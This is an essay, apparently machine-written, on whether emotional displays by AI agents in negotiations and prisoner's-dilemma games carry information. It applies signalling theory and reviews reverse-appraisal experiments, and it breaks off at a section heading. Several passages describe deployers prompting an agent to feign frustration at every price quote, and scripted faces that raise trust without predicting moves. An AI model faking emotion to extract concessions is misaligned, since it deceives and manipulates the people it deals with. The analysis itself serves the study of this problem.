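# Emotional displays by AI agents in bargaining and social dilemmas: information, empty talk or exploitation

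## Games, signals and what makes a display informative

AI agents now negotiate prices, and in laboratories they play games of cooperation with people and with one another. Many of them express emotion as they do so, through facial expressions, tone of voice or words. Any such expression counts as a display, whatever produces it. Economists and biologists have long studied when one party's behaviour gives another true information, and their concepts apply to these displays with little change.

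Suppose a company sends a purchasing agent, a language model with a budget, to buy a used forklift. The dealer asks €11,500, and the agent replies that it is "really disappointed" by the offer. The dealer would like to know the highest price the agent may accept. The reply seems to be evidence about that price, but it may not be.

In signalling theory, the agent is the sender, the dealer is the receiver, and the agent's price limit is its type, the hidden fact that the receiver wants to learn. Suppose that half of all such agents have a limit of €10,000 and half a limit of €12,000, that each will buy at any price up to its limit, and that the dealer could get €9,000 for the forklift elsewhere. Holding at €11,500 then earns the dealer an extra €2,500 half the time, or €1,250 on average. Cutting the price to €10,000 earns an extra €1,000 every time, so the dealer should hold.

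Now suppose that agents with the low limit write "really disappointed" after 60% of such quotes, and agents with the high limit after 20%. The display's likelihood ratio, which is how often one type shows it relative to the other, is 60/20 = 3. Under Bayes' rule, the dealer multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the probability of the low limit rises to 75%. Holding is then worth only €625, and the dealer should cut. A display is informative when its likelihood ratio differs from 1. An informative display can still be unreliable. In this example, a quarter of the agents that complain could have paid the full quote.

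These percentages will change. If dealers cut their price whenever an agent complains, a company with a €12,000 limit saves €1,500 by having its agent complain every time. Once every agent does this, whatever its company's limit, the ratio falls to 1 and the dealer learns nothing from the sentence. A dealer who still cuts the price in response gives up €250 a sale on average.

### The two games

In the forklift sale, the two sides bargain over price without knowing each other's limits, which are the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. Each side gains by making its own limit look tighter than it is, but both lose if a sale that would have suited them falls through.

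Much of the laboratory work on emotional displays uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) used the points below, which participants could turn into tickets for a $30 lottery. Each cell gives the row player's points first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
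|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (7 instead of 5) or defects (3 instead of 2). But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 3, when each could have had 5 if both had cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

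Repeating the game does not remove the problem if the players know which round is last. The last round is in effect a one-shot game, so both should defect in it. Cooperation in the round before cannot then be rewarded later, so both should defect there too. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* applies this reasoning to a 20-round game, working back to the first round. In practice, people often cooperate anyway.

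An uncertain ending changes the players' incentives. Let d be the chance, after each round, that another round follows, and suppose both players cooperate until one defects, after which both defect for good. Steady cooperation earns an expected 5/(1 − d) points. A player who defects at once earns 7 now and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 7 + 3d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well whenever d is one half or more. So a selfish player can have good reason to cooperate, and a partner trying to predict its choices needs to know both what sort of player it is and how much it expects from future rounds.

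### What free words can carry

An agent's complaint about a price is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. They argue that such messages can still be informative, because the receiver's response can hurt the sender, which may be reason enough to be honest. In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability but the employer does not. Suppose she would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in the hard job if it is low. She then wants the job that suits her, and the employer can believe what she says about her ability. If the hard job pays so well that she wants it either way, the employer learns nothing from her claim.

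The difference is whether a message is self-signalling, meaning that the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true. "Really disappointed" is not self-signalling in the forklift sale, because agents with either limit want the dealer to think the limit is low. It could be if dealers sometimes gave up on a buyer who complained and rang another customer. An agent with a €12,000 limit would then risk the €500 it would have saved at the quoted price for a chance to save €2,000. On these numbers, it would do better not to bluff if dealers walked away more than three times in four. An agent with a €10,000 limit could never have met the quote, so it would lose nothing by complaining. At that walk-away rate, the dealer could therefore infer the lower limit from a complaint, even though the message is free to send.

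*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) was the first paper to model the large range of cases between full honesty and noise. In a standard version of the model, a sender knows a number, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be 0.1 higher, a gap called the sender's bias. A precise report isn't credible, because the sender would always exaggerate a little, but the vague messages "below 0.3" and "above 0.3" can be. The receiver responds to them with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so every sender with a lower number prefers the low message, every sender with a higher number prefers the high one, and nobody gains by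 lying. As the bias grows, the dividing line moves down (it sits at ½ minus twice the bias), and at a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero and the messages no longer carry any information.

Emotional displays are coarse in this way. "Pleased" and "disappointed" do not state a figure, which may make them more credible where interests partly overlap. When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, talk cannot help. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on cheap talk, every equilibrium of such a game gives the players the same payoff as babbling, the term for messages unrelated to the truth. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, because if receivers ignore messages, senders have no reason to make them meaningful. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave like this when their interests are aligned. People start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker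 would want them to believe it.

People also tell the truth more often than the theory predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk beforehand achieved more of the possible gains from trade than self-interested players with private information could in theory. They infer that some people tell the truth even when it is against their interest. A receiver who has dealt mostly with people will therefore have learned, correctly, to give some weight to talk alone. Whether a language model's talk deserves the same weight has to be tested by experiment.

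Promises are harder to believe in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. "I will cooperate" is not self-signalling, because a cheat wants the other player to believe it just as much as a cooperator does. It is also not what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing, because the speaker gains by breaking the promise even if the other player believes it. If the game is repeated and the players don't know which round is the last, "I will cooperate for as long as you do" becomes self-committing, though a cheat would still want to say it.

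Talk of this second-best sort can still have large effects. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had people play repeated dilemmas against the language model GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one and higher stakes than in the table above (37, 30, 17 and 0). Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and in 84% when they could chat with the model once before play. The model opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games in every condition, so the chat can hardly have worked by helping people tell honest partners from cheats. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that it mainly helped people coordinate on an outcome the game already made possible.

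### When cost separates the types

If both types of sender want the receiver to believe the same thing, words alone will not distinguish them. The message has to be harder for one type to send. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell which are which. An amount y of education costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers will not acquire that amount if it is above 1, and able workers will if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches them nothing.

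The same reasoning applies to the one-shot dilemma. A cooperator here is a player who will cooperate in any case, and a cheat is one who will defect in any case. The receiver must prefer to cooperate with a cooperator. Nobody who cared only about points would, but Farrell and Rabin report that people in experiments with moderate stakes often behave as though they want to cooperate if the other player does. What is this receiver's trust worth to each type?

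- A cooperator gets 5 if the receiver trusts it and 2 if not, a gain of 3.
- A cheat gets 7 if the receiver trusts it and 3 if not, a gain of 4.

A display that wins trust therefore separates cooperators from cheats only if the cooperator loses less than 3 points by showing it and the cheat loses more than 4. If both lose the same amount, the display can't identify cooperators. Both show it when the loss is below 3 points, including when it is zero, only the cheat shows it between 3 and 4, and neither shows it above 4. Spence's two groups of workers gained equally from a good reputation, so he needed only a difference in what they gave up to send the signal. In the dilemma the cheat gains more from trust than the cooperator does, so the difference must be large enough to outweigh this extra gain.

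Biologists reached a similar result in a different way. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that the ornaments animals use to attract mates are handicaps to survival, and that they persuade because they test the bearer's quality. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modelled the idea mathematically and found that the signal fails if it imposes no handicap or if it handicaps good and bad males equally. In his model, the harm from signalling a little more, relative to the benefit of looking a little better, must be greater for worse males.

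Honest signals do not have to be expensive, although many readers concluded from this that they do. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) showed that an honest sender may pay nothing, or even profit from the signal, provided that a dishonest one would lose by sending it. The same is true in the dilemma, where the two conditions set no minimum on what the cooperator pays. A deposit of 5 points that a player forfeits by defecting would cost a cooperator nothing and leave a cheat with 2 points, less than the 3 it gets without trust. A message whose cost makes it worth sending for one type and not for another is usually called a "costly signal", but the cost that keeps the signal honest is the one the cheat would have to bear. In repeated games, costs that both sides pay at the start of a long relationship can have a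 similar effect.

Some signs need no such arrangement because their mechanism ties them to what they indicate, so a sender cannot easily fake them. Such a sign is called an index. For example, a cat that arches its back can look only as large as its skeleton, muscles and fur allow. *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* distinguishes indices, which are impossible to fake, from costly signals, which are too costly to fake. (Spence used "index" differently, for any visible attribute that people cannot alter at will, such as age.) People often treat one another's faces as something close to an index, because emotional expressions tend to come out spontaneously. A typed sentence has no such tie to a budget, since the same model can write "really disappointed" whatever limit its instructions contain.

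### Where an agent's displays come from

Affective computing is the field that builds machines to recognise and express emotion. Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, named it in a 1995 technical report and defined it broadly in her book *Affective Computing* (1997) as all computing that relates to emotion, arises from it or deliberately influences it. Agents today produce emotional displays in roughly three ways, and the likelihood ratio depends on which one the agent uses.

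In laboratory studies, the display usually comes from a script. De Melo and Terada gave a computer player a virtual face and two patterns of expression. The cooperative pattern showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the computer had exploited the participant. The competitive pattern showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after mutual cooperation, as if the computer had missed a chance to exploit. Both patterns showed anger when the participant exploited the computer, so anger did not distinguish them. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, later showed pictures of such faces to AI models playing the same game. In these designs, joy indicates which pattern is in use only when combined with the outcome it follows. Psychologists call inferring a sender's goals from such a reaction reverse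 appraisal.

In the 2020 experiment, De Melo and Terada paired each pattern of faces with both a generous and an extortionate strategy, so that they could measure the effect of the faces separately. After mutual cooperation, the generous strategy always cooperated again and the extortionate one did so 69.2% of the time, whichever face the computer showed. The faces therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1 as a guide to the computer's next move. Participants who faced the generous strategy still cooperated more when the faces were cooperative. A display can thus change what people do without being informative, so people's responses to an agent's emotions don't show that those emotions are informative.

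In commercial use, an agent may express disappointment because its deployer, the company or person using it, has instructed it to sound let down by every first offer. The dealer then learns something about the deployer's tactics but nothing about its price limit. The same words would be highly informative if the agent were instructed to complain only when a quote exceeds the limit, but a buyer in a price negotiation has little reason to give that instruction.

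Often nobody instructs the model to display emotion, and the display is a habit from training. Language models learn from human writing, in which people mostly express disappointment after disappointing events, and developers then train them further towards replies that people rate well. A model that can see its limit might therefore complain more often about quotes above it. Or it might complain about all quotes, because buyers in its training text tend to complain. To find out which, researchers would have to compare what the model says under different limits.

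That comparison would not show whether the agent feels anything. Whether a display predicts conduct is a separate question from whether an emotion lies behind it, though the two are easy to confuse because in people they so often coincide. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two simple learning programs play a version of Sobel and Crawford's game. Each program was little more than a table of numbers that it updated after every round. The sender's messages came to carry information about what it knew, though less as its interests moved away from the receiver's, and nobody supposes that either program felt anything. The opposite case is just as possible. An agent might feel something like real disappointment at every quote it received, whatever its limit, and telling the dealer so would reveal nothing about the limit.

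## The view that displays reveal an agent's goals

The strongest case that emotional displays can be informative comes from affective computing, mostly from work by Celso de Melo, a computer scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, with Jonathan Gratch and Peter Carnevale of the University of Southern California and Kazunori Terada of Gifu University in Japan. They argue that someone who knows what has just happened and then sees how an agent reacts can work out what the agent wants.

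The argument starts from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories on which emotions arise when people judge events against their own goals. Gratch and de Melo (2019), in *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making*, describe four steps. An event happens, the person appraises it, the appraisal produces an emotion, and the emotion shows. The theories differ in detail but largely agree on which judgements matter. In a social dilemma, the two most useful are whether the outcome helps or hinders the person's goals and, if it hinders them, who is to blame:

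- Joy follows an outcome that helps.
- Sadness follows an outcome that hinders.
- Anger follows an outcome that hinders and is someone else's fault.
- Regret follows an outcome that hinders and is one's own fault.

Other judgements, such as how certain the outcome is and whether the person can cope with it, help distinguish more emotions, like hope and fear.

On this theory, the same event can produce different emotions in people with different goals. Appraisal produces an emotion from an event and a person's goals. In reverse appraisal, an observer who knows the event and sees the emotion tries to infer the goals.

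### Working backwards from a smile

Suppose two players both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, earning 5 points each, and one of them looks regretful. If the theory is right, that player dislikes the outcome and blames itself. A player who cares only about its own points would react this way because it could have earned 7 by defecting, but a player who wants both sides to do well would not, because 10 is the highest combined score possible.

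Now suppose the player has exploited the other, scoring 7 points to the other's 2. Joy fits a player that cares only about its own score, while regret fits one that cares about the joint total, which is 9 but would have been 10 if the player had cooperated.

| What happened | Joy suggests | Regret suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (5 each) | It values the joint result | It wanted the 7 points |
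| It exploited the other (7 against 2) | It values its own gain | It values the joint result |

Real displays are less regular than this, so the observer can only estimate probabilities. Suppose half of all partners are cooperators and half are competitors, and that after mutual cooperation 80% of cooperators smile and 20% of competitors do. Among 100 partners, 40 cooperators and 10 competitors will smile, so a smile raises the observer's estimate that a partner is a cooperator from 50% to 80%. A second smile after another such round would raise it to 94%, provided that each type's chance of smiling doesn't depend on what it did before. If the partner does not smile the first time, the estimate falls to 20%.

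After exploitation the rates might be reversed, with 20% of cooperators and 80% of competitors smiling. A smile would then lower a 50% estimate that the agent is a cooperator to 20%, even without counting the defection itself as evidence. On the reverse-appraisal account, a smile's meaning depends on when it appears. Carnevale said in USC Dornsife's *I Can See it on Your Face* that "a smile at the wrong time can discourage cooperation." Some earlier researchers had instead treated a genuine smile as a sign of cooperation wherever it appeared.

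### The first experiments

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011), in *Reverse Appraisal*, had students play 25 rounds of the dilemma against each of two animated computer characters. The points were the same as those given earlier, except that mutual defection was worth 4 points instead of 3. Every character began with the same five moves, four of them cooperative, and then played tit-for-tat, copying the participant's move from the previous round.

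The characters differed only in their facial expressions. A "cooperative" character showed joy after mutual cooperation, and a "competitive" one showed joy after exploiting the participant. Both showed anger when the participant exploited them. A control character showed no emotion.

In the first experiment, participants cooperated with the cooperative character in 34.2% of rounds and with the control in 24.3%. In the second, participants cooperated with the competitive character and the control equally often, in 23.2% of rounds. The third experiment compared the cooperative and competitive characters, and overall cooperation rates were nearly the same, at 41.3% and 39.3%. The 20 people who met the competitive character first cooperated more with the cooperative one (44.0% against 32.2%). The 14 who met the cooperative character first cooperated more with the competitive one (49.4% against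 37.4%), although a gap of that size in so small a group could easily be chance.

De Melo and colleagues explain the first of these order effects as a version of good cop, bad cop, in which people warm to a friendly partner after a tough one. That may be so, but someone who infers goals from faces should be able to do it in either order. Surprisingly, people in the third experiment also still thought the competitive character fairly likely to cooperate next time after it had smiled at exploiting them (4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7).

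Such inferences are hard to isolate when people play an actual game, because each participant sees a different sequence of outcomes. In *Reverse appraisal*, De Melo, Gratch and colleagues (2012) therefore asked 405 people online to imagine the first round of a game. Each person was told one outcome, watched characters react to it with different faces, and rated how likely each character was to cooperate in the next round. When the character had exploited them, the average rating was 4.56 if it looked guilty, 3.11 if it looked neutral and 2.37 if it looked happy. After mutual cooperation, joy raised the rating from 3.18 to 4.70. After mutual defection, the faces made no difference.

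### Testing the mechanism

*Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014) provides the fullest evidence, from five experiments. In the first, each of 40 people played 25 rounds against only one character, which avoided order effects. The character defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat. For half the participants it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, and for the other half it showed the reverse. Participants cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first pattern and 23.8% with the second. The size of this effect is uncertain because each group had 20 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 40 percentage points.

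The second experiment tested whether the facial expression itself matters or only the appraisal that people read in it. In the experiment, 926 people imagined playing the game with a character that reacted with a facial expression, a typed statement of the matching appraisal, both or neither. The joy statement was "I like this outcome", and the regret statement was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". The table gives participants' average ratings, again from 1 to 7, of how likely the character was to cooperate next.

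| Outcome and emotion | Face | Text | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| Character exploited, regret | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |
| Character exploited, joy | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |

In the first three rows, a typed sentence had about as much effect as a facial expression, and adding the expression to the sentence changed little. This is hard to explain if people respond to emotional faces mainly by mimicking them and coming to feel the same emotion, since a sentence has no expression to mimic. The findings may therefore also apply to agents that communicate only in text, as many now do.

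The last row fits less well, because joy after exploitation had no effect here, although it had lowered expectations in the 2012 study. De Melo and colleagues suggest that ratings may already have been near the lowest that people will give, or that people assume an exploiter is pleased and so learn nothing from seeing it smile. The second explanation agrees with Bayes' rule. If nearly every player of any type looks happy after exploiting someone, the smile's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

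In the remaining experiments, de Melo and colleagues tested whether people infer an appraisal first and an intention second. In the third experiment, 145 students played 15 rounds. After seeing the character's reaction, and before choosing their next move, they rated how far the outcome suited the character's goals and whom the character blamed. A mediation analysis then estimated the indirect effect, meaning the part of the display's effect on their choices that these ratings accounted for. For joy after mutual cooperation, the estimate was 0.24 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.38), where zero would mean no indirect effect. Almost all of it came from the belief that the outcome suited the character's goals. For regret after exploitation, nearly all of the indirect effect came from the belief that the character blamed itself.

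Such an analysis can mislead because a participant in a trusting mood might rate the character's appraisals kindly and also cooperate, without the first causing the second. The last two experiments therefore varied each link directly. In the fourth, 1,256 people saw one of five faces after one of the four possible outcomes, and the faces changed the perceived appraisals. The faces' effect on expected cooperation clearly depended on the outcome, as reverse appraisal predicts, but there was no consistent effect when averaged over all the outcomes. In the fifth, 426 people read statements of the appraisals instead of seeing faces, and their expectations followed much the same pattern.

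Together these experiments are good evidence that inference plays a large part in how people respond to displays in this game. They do not rule out that participants' own feelings also contributed, since nobody measured them. De Melo and colleagues accept this, and add that the prisoner's dilemma may favour inference because predicting the other player's next move is so obviously useful.

Gratch and de Melo also concede that reverse appraisal could correctly describe how people read emotions even if appraisal theory is wrong about where emotions come from. This concession matters more for AI than the previous one, because people might be using only a folk theory of emotion, which they could apply just as readily to a machine that appraises nothing.

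### Modelling the reader

The same group built a statistical model of how people interpret these displays in *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making* (de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2012), training it on the answers of the 405 people who had imagined the game. When a character had just cooperated with the participant, the model gave a 72% probability that a person would judge the character likely to cooperate again if it smiled, and 24% if its face was neutral. When the character had exploited the participant, the figures were 67% if it looked guilty, 25% if it looked neutral and 18% if it smiled.

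A version of the model given only the outcome of the round always predicted that people expected defection, which matched their judgements 62.4% of the time. Adding the emotion raised this to 69.9%. Adding appraisals as an intermediate step brought no further improvement on the same data, but it let the model handle reactions expressed in words, where it matched 66.7% of judgements, compared with 57.5% for the versions without appraisals. These percentages measure how well the model reproduces people's expectations, not whether those expectations were correct.

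Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, went further and modelled how an observer might infer a partner's social preferences over a whole game. They describe the partner by an angle θ, its social value orientation, which fixes how it weighs its own points against the other player's:

value = cos θ × own points + sin θ × other's points

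At 0° the partner cares only about its own points, and at 45° it gives both players' points equal weight. With the payoffs in the previous section's table, a partner at 0° values exploiting the other player at 7 and mutual cooperation at 5. A partner at 45° values them at about 6.4 and 7.1, so it prefers mutual cooperation.

The model converts these values into probabilities of showing each emotion. It multiplies each value by a constant, which sets how sharply the partner distinguishes between outcomes, and raises the number e to that power. The probability of joy is the result for the actual outcome divided by the result for the partner's favourite outcome. After mutual cooperation or exploitation, the remainder is the probability of regret. If the constant is 1, a fair-minded partner (45°) is certain to show joy after mutual cooperation, its favourite outcome. For a selfish partner (0°),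 the probability is e to the power of 5 − 7, or about 0.14. One smile after mutual cooperation is therefore evidence, by about 7 to 1, that the partner is fair-minded rather than selfish.

The observer uses the partner's moves as evidence in a similar way. After each round, the observer multiplies the earlier estimate by the likelihoods of the move and the emotion. In one example, the observer starts with an estimate of 0°, which represents a bad reputation. After 20 rounds in which the partner plays generously and shows cooperative emotions, the estimate is 41° and the predicted probability of cooperation is 69%.

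Terada and colleagues compared the model with data from 711 people who had played 20 rounds against computer characters in an earlier experiment. The inferred angles correlated with how people rated the character's reputation at the end (r = 0.36), and the predicted chance of cooperation correlated with what people expected in the last round (r = 0.42). The model captures a real tendency, but these correlations account for only about 13% and 18% of the variation between people. It doesn't include individual differences, such as some people trusting moves more than faces. The probabilities linking preferences to emotions come from theory, and nobody has checked them against the displays of real players.

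In a negotiation over several issues, each side may not know which issues matter most to the other, and both may gain if one reads the other's display correctly. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, cite a 2023 experiment by Sato, Terada and Gratch in which people watched an AI's emotional reactions before bargaining with it. The reactions helped them infer its preferences and reach agreements that served both sides well. Suppose the agent buying the forklift cares mainly about early delivery and the dealer mainly about price. If the agent looks pleased when offered an early date, the dealer learns which concession is worth making. The agent has some reason to be honest about this, although it might not want the dealer to know exactly how much the date is worth to it.

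### The same moves behind both faces

In the founding experiments, as in de Melo and Terada's 2020 study, the characters' facial expressions did not predict their next moves, which is awkward for this view. Both characters in the 2014 game played tit-for-tat, yet participants cooperated almost twice as often with the character that showed one pattern of expressions as with the other. Participants could not have been detecting the characters' real goals either, since the characters had none beyond the experimenters' script.

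This misreading did not always hurt the people who made it. Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 5 points a round and steady defection earns 4, so the cooperative face encouraged the better strategy and the competitive face discouraged it. Against a partner that exploits cooperation, the cooperative face would encourage a mistake. The Bayesian model by Terada and colleagues can make the same error. When an extortionate strategy came with cooperative expressions, the model inferred a more generous partner than the strategy warranted, because its likelihoods rested on the wrong assumption that the expressions arose from the partner's preferences.

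Defenders of the view can reply that the experiments were deliberately designed this way. If the cooperative face had come with more cooperative moves, nobody could have told which one changed the participants' behaviour. The studies show how people read displays, and whether that reading is accurate depends on what produces the display. When the display comes from another person, the reading seems to be somewhat accurate. Gratch and de Melo describe a 2015 study by Stratou and colleagues in which pairs of players could see each other over video but could not talk, and players' smiles predicted their own cooperation.

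Opponents apparently noticed when a player's expression signalled cooperation, and were more likely to defect against that player. This supports the claim that expressions carry information other players can use. It also shows that they may use it against the sender, so an honest display of goodwill does not always bring cooperation in return.

### Computing the display from the goal

The more ambitious reply is that designers can make an agent's displays accurate. De Melo and colleagues present appraisal theory as a way of "translating the beliefs, desires and intentions of machines into intuitive human-readable signals". A designer would give the agent an objective and have it score each outcome. The agent would show regret if a different move would have led to an outcome it scores higher, and joy if not. After mutual cooperation, an agent that maximises its own points would show regret,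 because defecting would have earned it 7, while an agent that maximises the joint total would show joy. If the agent had exploited the other player, the first kind would show joy and the second regret. The same rule generates both of the patterns that the experimenters had scripted by hand, and each pattern depends on the agent's objective.

In *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions*, Ghafurian, Budnarain and Hoey (2019) built an agent, Aria, partly along these lines. Aria played 25 rounds of a dilemma in which each player either gave two coins to the other or took one. One set of rules determined Aria's emotions from the payoffs, the recent moves and the emotion the player chose to show. If the player took a coin but showed regret, for example, Aria became hopeful instead of fearful. A second set then chose her next action based on that emotion. She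 started out hopeful, for instance, so she cooperated in the first round. Because her emotions helped determine her moves, her expressions could in principle help a player predict them, which was impossible with the 2014 characters.

Among 117 participants, Aria seemed more human than versions with random emotions or none, and people who found the agent more human also enjoyed the game more and cooperated more. However, the experiment tested how human the agent seemed, and its questionnaire did not measure how well people understood Aria's goals. It shows that a designer can link an agent's emotions to its actions, but not how much players learn from that link.

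De Melo and colleagues argued in 2012 that such displays could be useful even between machines, because an emotion is a much shorter message than a full account of an agent's beliefs and goals. But the method needs an explicit objective. Aria's rules refer to coins, and a designer can write them down. A language model that negotiates from written instructions has no list of scores to base its displays on, so a designer would have to build one or find another way to connect its words to its goals.

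Even where the method works, a display is informative only if competitive agents use the method too. Their designers have a reason not to, since an agent that cheats also gains from being trusted. The experiments suggest that people will cooperate more with an agent that smiles after mutual cooperation and shows regret after exploiting them, whatever its real objective. They cannot tell from the smile alone whether the agent computed it from its goals or a designer chose it for its effect.

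## The view that AI displays are empty talk

The opposing view is that a receiver should ignore an AI agent's emotional displays, at least when the agent would gain from a favourable response whatever its type. Proponents argue that human displays are informative because they are hard to fake, but a deployer can set an agent's tone with just a line in a prompt.

### Emotions as guarantees

The economist Thomas Schelling saw that losing one's temper can help in bargaining. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, illustrate this with a house seller who storms out after a low offer. The buyer knows that a calm seller with no better offer should eventually accept, but a furious one might refuse even at a loss, so the buyer has a reason to offer more.

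The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions act as guarantors of threats and promises, and Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). On their account, guilt and sympathy make people keep promises they would gain by breaking, and anger makes people carry out threats even when doing so harms them. These emotions help people only if others can see them beforehand and those who lack them can't easily imitate them. As Collins explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, people would stop relying on a sign that anyone could copy, and copying it would then bring no benefit.

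Biologists call a version of this problem the green beard. A gene might give its carriers a green beard and make them kind to anyone else who has one. A mutant with the beard but without the kindness would receive favours and return none, so its descendants would spread. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* explains that Frank and Hirshleifer try to avoid this with a model in which the same emotion motivates the generosity and produces the display, so a cheat cannot easily have the display without the generosity.

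Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, reject the game theory behind Frank's account. The argument about AI depends only on the simpler claim that people's displays and conduct tend to go together.

### Whether human faces predict cooperation

Reed and DeScioli describe a 2012 experiment by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt in which strangers talked freely before playing the prisoner's dilemma once. The researchers filmed the conversations and coded each player's facial movements. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true both of smiles that tighten the muscle around the eyes, which people find hard to produce at will, and of smiles that do not. Their partners did not clearly cooperate more in return, perhaps because they doubted the smiles or saw a chance to exploit a cooperator.

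In *Honest signaling in trust interactions*, Centorrino, Djemaï and colleagues (2015) had 84 people in Toulouse record short video clips. In Lyon, 198 people watched the clips before deciding whether to send the person shown €4 or, in other trials, €8. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the recipient could keep all of it, two-thirds or half. People whose smiles looked more genuine returned more on average. A smile that viewers rated one standard deviation more genuine was worth about $1.30 to senders over the two trials. Smiles also looked more genuine when the stake was higher, so they gave information about the amount of money involved as well as the person's character.

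Similarly, *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas* (Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch, 2017) cites work by Brosig and colleagues in which observers could predict from people's expressions whether they would cooperate. But the title of *Defectors Cannot Be Detected* suggests that this is not always possible. *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced* (Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano, 2024) used still photographs and found only a weak relationship.

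It is also unclear how far the difficulty of faking explains the link between displays and cooperation where it exists. If it were the whole explanation, the easily faked smiles in the 2012 experiment should not have predicted cooperation. Similarly, *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* reports that contestants who started the laughter tended to cooperate, although laughing is no harder for a cheat than for a cooperator. People may fake less often than they could. If so, the human evidence does not show whether language models have learned the same habit from human writing.

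Reed and DeScioli, working with the psychologist Steven Pinker, tested how people respond to anger. One player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the split or destroy the whole sum. Before the offer, the responder sent a demand and a short video. An angry face raised the average offer when she demanded 70%, but made no difference when she demanded 50%, because proposers already had reason to believe she would reject less. In a separate game, people gave about 17 cents to a partner who looked sad about a loss they couldn't verify, and about 11 cents to one with a neutral face. When the experimenters confirmed the loss, the sad face no longer increased giving.

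So people seem to treat an emotional face as support for a claim they would otherwise doubt. But the partner in these videos was an actress with a preset message, and her expressions were not evidence of anything. Few negotiators can scowl so convincingly on request, but anyone who deploys an AI agent can make it do so with a prompt.

### What a prompt removes

Suppose the deployer tells the forklift agent to pay up to €12,000 and to express frustration at every quote. A human buyer who is delighted with a quote has to hide that delight and act frustrated in front of the dealer. In a text negotiation with the agent, the dealer sees only the sentences it sends, with no face or voice that could show the frustration is faked. An animated face would not help the dealer, because the deployer would control that too.

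Faking a smile also takes a human buyer some effort. In an earlier version of their study, *Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (2011), Centorrino and colleagues give the example of a job interview. Candidates can rarely smile convincingly on demand, so they work hard at being agreeable until the smile comes naturally. This takes more effort if they don't already feel friendly towards the other person. In *Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond* (2018), Danvers and Shiota similarly propose that smiling at the right moments in a conversation takes attention. They tested the idea on 123 pairs of strangers.

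A language model processes each of the dealer's messages anyway, and generating a frustrated reply takes about as much computation as generating a neutral one. It also takes the same amount whether the agent's limit is €10,000 or €12,000, so the computation can't help the dealer tell which limit the agent has.

The most important loss for Frank's theory is the connection between an emotional display and the behavior that follows it. The rage that shows on a human seller's face also makes the seller walk out. An AI agent's tone and price limit can come from separate lines of a prompt, so the deployer can change one without changing the other. However, training may still connect a model's words to its choices.

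Reputation may still partly deter deployers from having their agents fake emotion. People who often fake anger become known for it, but a deployer can avoid this by giving its agent a new name for every purchase. A company that buys forklifts each month under its own name still risks its reputation, so the deterrent depends on how the market identifies buyers.

The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that people value empathy because others have only a limited amount to give, so receiving it shows that someone chose to give it to them. An AI agent can express equal sympathy to ten thousand suppliers at once, so no supplier can infer from it that they matter more to the deployer than the rest.

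### Why receivers should ignore a free display

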